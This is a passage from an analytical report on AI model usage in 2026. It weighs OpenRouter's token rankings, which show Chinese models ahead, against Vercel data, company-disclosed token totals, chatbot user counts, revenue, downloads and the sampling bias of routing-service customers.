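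OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, so it isn't comparable with Google's larger total. CnTechPost reports that Volcano Engine was the third company in the world to reach 100 trillion tokens a day. If the other two were Google and OpenAI, as seems likely, OpenAI's full total was at least 100 trillion tokens a day, more than four times its API traffic. Google and OpenAI together would then have processed more tokens than all of China, even counting ByteDance's videos. This guess rests on one newspaper's ranking, but it makes a Chinese lead in worldwide tokens that spring look doubtful.

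Microsoft's total is the oldest, dating from mid-2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's Foundry platform had processed over 500 trillion tokens "this year". Yang takes this to mean the first half of 2025, which gives 2.8 trillion a day, but Nadella may have meant Microsoft's full financial year, which ends in June and would give 1.4 trillion. More recently the company has reported only how many large customers it has. Microsoft (2026) counted over 300 on track to process a trillion tokens each during the year, which implies at least about 0.8 trillion a day.

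It is also unclear whether ByteDance's count includes use by its own apps. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) describes the June figure as calls to the Doubao model, which could include those apps. KrASIA describes the same 180 trillion as use of Volcano Engine's products for selling access to models, which suggests outside customers. The 50% growth KrASIA reports is probably since March, not since the end of 2025 as it says, because 50% growth since December would put ByteDance at 120 trillion that month, more than the total for the whole country.

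Adding up these totals counts some tokens twice. When OpenRouter forwards a request to Gemini, Google presumably includes the same tokens in its API figure. Companies may also count cached text differently, which could change the totals severalfold for services with many agents.

Even so, OpenRouter grew much faster than the large companies. In March its traffic was about an eighth of Google's direct API use. In the week of October 19 it handled 188 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion a day, more than half of Google's figure for that month. OpenRouter's small size was therefore a much stronger objection at the time of the crossover than by autumn.

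### Traffic on Vercel's routing service

Vercel's AI Gateway is the closest comparison, because it does much the same job as OpenRouter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) covers traffic from more than 200,000 developer teams. In April 2026, Google had 38% of the tokens, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 13% and xAI 10%, which leaves at most 13% for all Chinese models. On OpenRouter, CodeSOTA found that six Chinese companies had 52% of the tokens in the four weeks to mid-April. Chinese models therefore had 1.4 times the tokens of the leading American companies on OpenRouter, but at most 0.15 times on Vercel. These ratios differ by a factor of about nine or more, so at least one of the services was very unrepresentative of worldwide use.

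Chinese models then rose quickly on Vercel too. Its monthly reports add up the shares of four Chinese makers of open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives their combined share as 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives 36% by July. The Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine had 34% in the crossover week, about five months before Vercel's customers reached a similar level.

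In August, open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel looked similar to Chinese models' share on OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) found that open-weight models had a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on August 22 and about half over the previous two months. Some of those models may have been American. On OpenRouter, the Chinese models in the top twenty had 57% of tokens in the week of August 3.

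The delay fits the idea that OpenRouter gives an early view of the market, but Vercel's customers may have been waiting for better or cheaper models. The models behind OpenRouter's crossover had seen little use on Vercel by April. DeepSeek had less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April and about a quarter in July, mostly from V4 Flash, which was not available in February. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in June and July, accounted for most of the growth in spending on open-weight models.

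Counting teams instead of tokens still favors American companies. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) lists the ten models used by the largest share of teams between mid-August and mid-November. Typesafe's Jev was first with 19%, and the other nine came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No model from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot made the list, although Chinese models had been processing a large part of the tokens, so relatively few teams must have sent them a lot of text.

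Vercel competes with OpenRouter and benefits when customers use several models, and its reports advise them to do so. It has no obvious reason to favor either country. Its spending figures, which use list prices, resemble OpenRouter's. In July the four Chinese companies had nearly 9% of spending on Vercel, and Anthropic had 65%.

### Businesses, chatbot users, revenue and downloads

Counts of businesses using open models give much lower figures than token counts. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. This includes American models such as Gemma, so the share using a Chinese model was probably lower. Microsoft reported in the spring that 5,000 Foundry customers had used open-source models. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* puts the number of paying Foundry customers at more than 40,000 in July, so the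 proportion was probably similar to Vercel's. Both companies sell open and closed models, but Microsoft also has a large financial stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated the Ramp payment records that Nolan used in August, so those records also differ from OpenRouter's token ranking. But they don't cover companies that run Qwen on their own servers.

American companies were far ahead in chatbot users. Besides ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, Google's Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and more than a billion by October 2026. The best figure for a Chinese app is older. Sacra's *Doubao as ByteDance's AI Moat* gives Doubao 157 million monthly users in August 2025, when it overtook DeepSeek as China's most popular AI app. Even if that number had tripled by March, Doubao would have been well behind both American apps.

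User counts come from companies with products to promote, and they can hide big differences in how much people use those products. OpenAI, which was raising money at the time, also reported that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly visits and sessions as the next largest AI app. That is hard to reconcile with Google's 750 million users unless many of them open Gemini only occasionally.

Estimates from the measurement company Comscore offer an outside check for the United States. Rijo reports that, by these estimates, ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026 and Gemini received 30%. Any Chinese assistants among the seven therefore received at most 20% combined, and probably far less, because Claude also gained share that year. Comscore did not publish panel sizes or margins of error for these figures.

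The American lead is even wider in revenue. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month by March, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026) gives a matching quarterly total. ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, had originally aimed for 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion) in all of 2026, less than OpenAI earned in one month, though it later raised that target. OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions, but the gap is too large for subscriptions alone to explain.

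Download counts agree best with OpenRouter's data, though they show a smaller lead for Chinese models over American open models. Pichai reported in April that developers had downloaded Google's open models over 500 million times. Falcao puts Qwen's downloads at more than 600 million, without citing a source, and Minevich later put them at one billion. Each download counts once, whether the model is then used heavily or never, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

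### Sample size and selection

A small random sample can describe a very large population. If a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen people a question on which opinion is evenly divided, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

A random sample of a given size has almost the same margin of error for a city of a million people as for a country of a billion. OpenRouter handled about 1.1 billion text requests a week in late 2025. If those had been a random sample of the world's requests, the margin of error would have been about 0.003 percentage points.

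But developers choose whether to use OpenRouter, and that choice is related to which models they use. A company that wants only Claude gains little from access to 400 models. It would pay $5,500 in fees to buy $100,000 of credit through OpenRouter, which it could avoid by buying from Anthropic. A developer who wants to compare ten models and switch to a cheaper one next month gets much more for the fee. Anyone using free variants pays no fee on those requests.

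*AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, by Sacra, which researches private companies, draws much the same distinction between routing services. It describes OpenRouter's typical customer as a developer who wants "the cheapest useful model from a giant menu". Vercel attracts teams that already build their apps on its platform, and Kong serves large firms that want to control which employees and programs can use each model.

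Vercel's customers can change models with one line of code, and they do it often. Of the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Yet Chinese models had at most 13% of Vercel's tokens in April, so easy switching alone can't explain their 52% on OpenRouter. More likely explanations are free variants, which supplied much of the Chinese total in early April, and OpenRouter customers who look harder for low prices.

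Tunguz concluded from OpenRouter's 2025 data that makers of closed models can still charge more for critical work, though the underlying comparison mixes models of very different quality. In a later post on OpenRouter's rankings, Tunguz wrote that open models were still only "a fraction of overall inference", the total work that models do for users.

Falcao argues that OpenRouter's result matters because informed developers can choose any model there, while much of China's national total comes from video and ByteDance's consumer apps. Others criticize the sample for consisting of such developers. Falcao's argument is a good reason to take the ranking seriously as a record of what these developers prefer, but it doesn't make them representative of banks, ChatGPT users or programmers with a Claude subscription.

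In CodeSOTA's count for the four weeks to mid-April, OpenRouter handled about 0.36 trillion tokens a day for Google's models and 0.27 trillion for OpenAI's. Those amounts were equal to about 1.6% of the direct API traffic Google disclosed and 1.2% of what OpenAI disclosed. ByteDance, by far the largest Chinese company by tokens, was not among the six Chinese companies in the count, so almost none of its use went through OpenRouter.

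It is unknown what percentage of the successful Chinese companies' total use went through OpenRouter. Together the six had about 1.4 trillion tokens a day there. If that was only about 3% of their worldwide use, they matched Google's and OpenAI's combined API traffic of 45 trillion tokens a day. If it was 10%, they had about 14 trillion tokens a day, less than a third of the American companies' API traffic. MiniMax, StepFun and Xiaomi were little known outside China and had few other ways to reach foreign developers, so 10% seems more plausible than 3% for their use abroad. The percentage could easily be lower for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have large businesses of their own.
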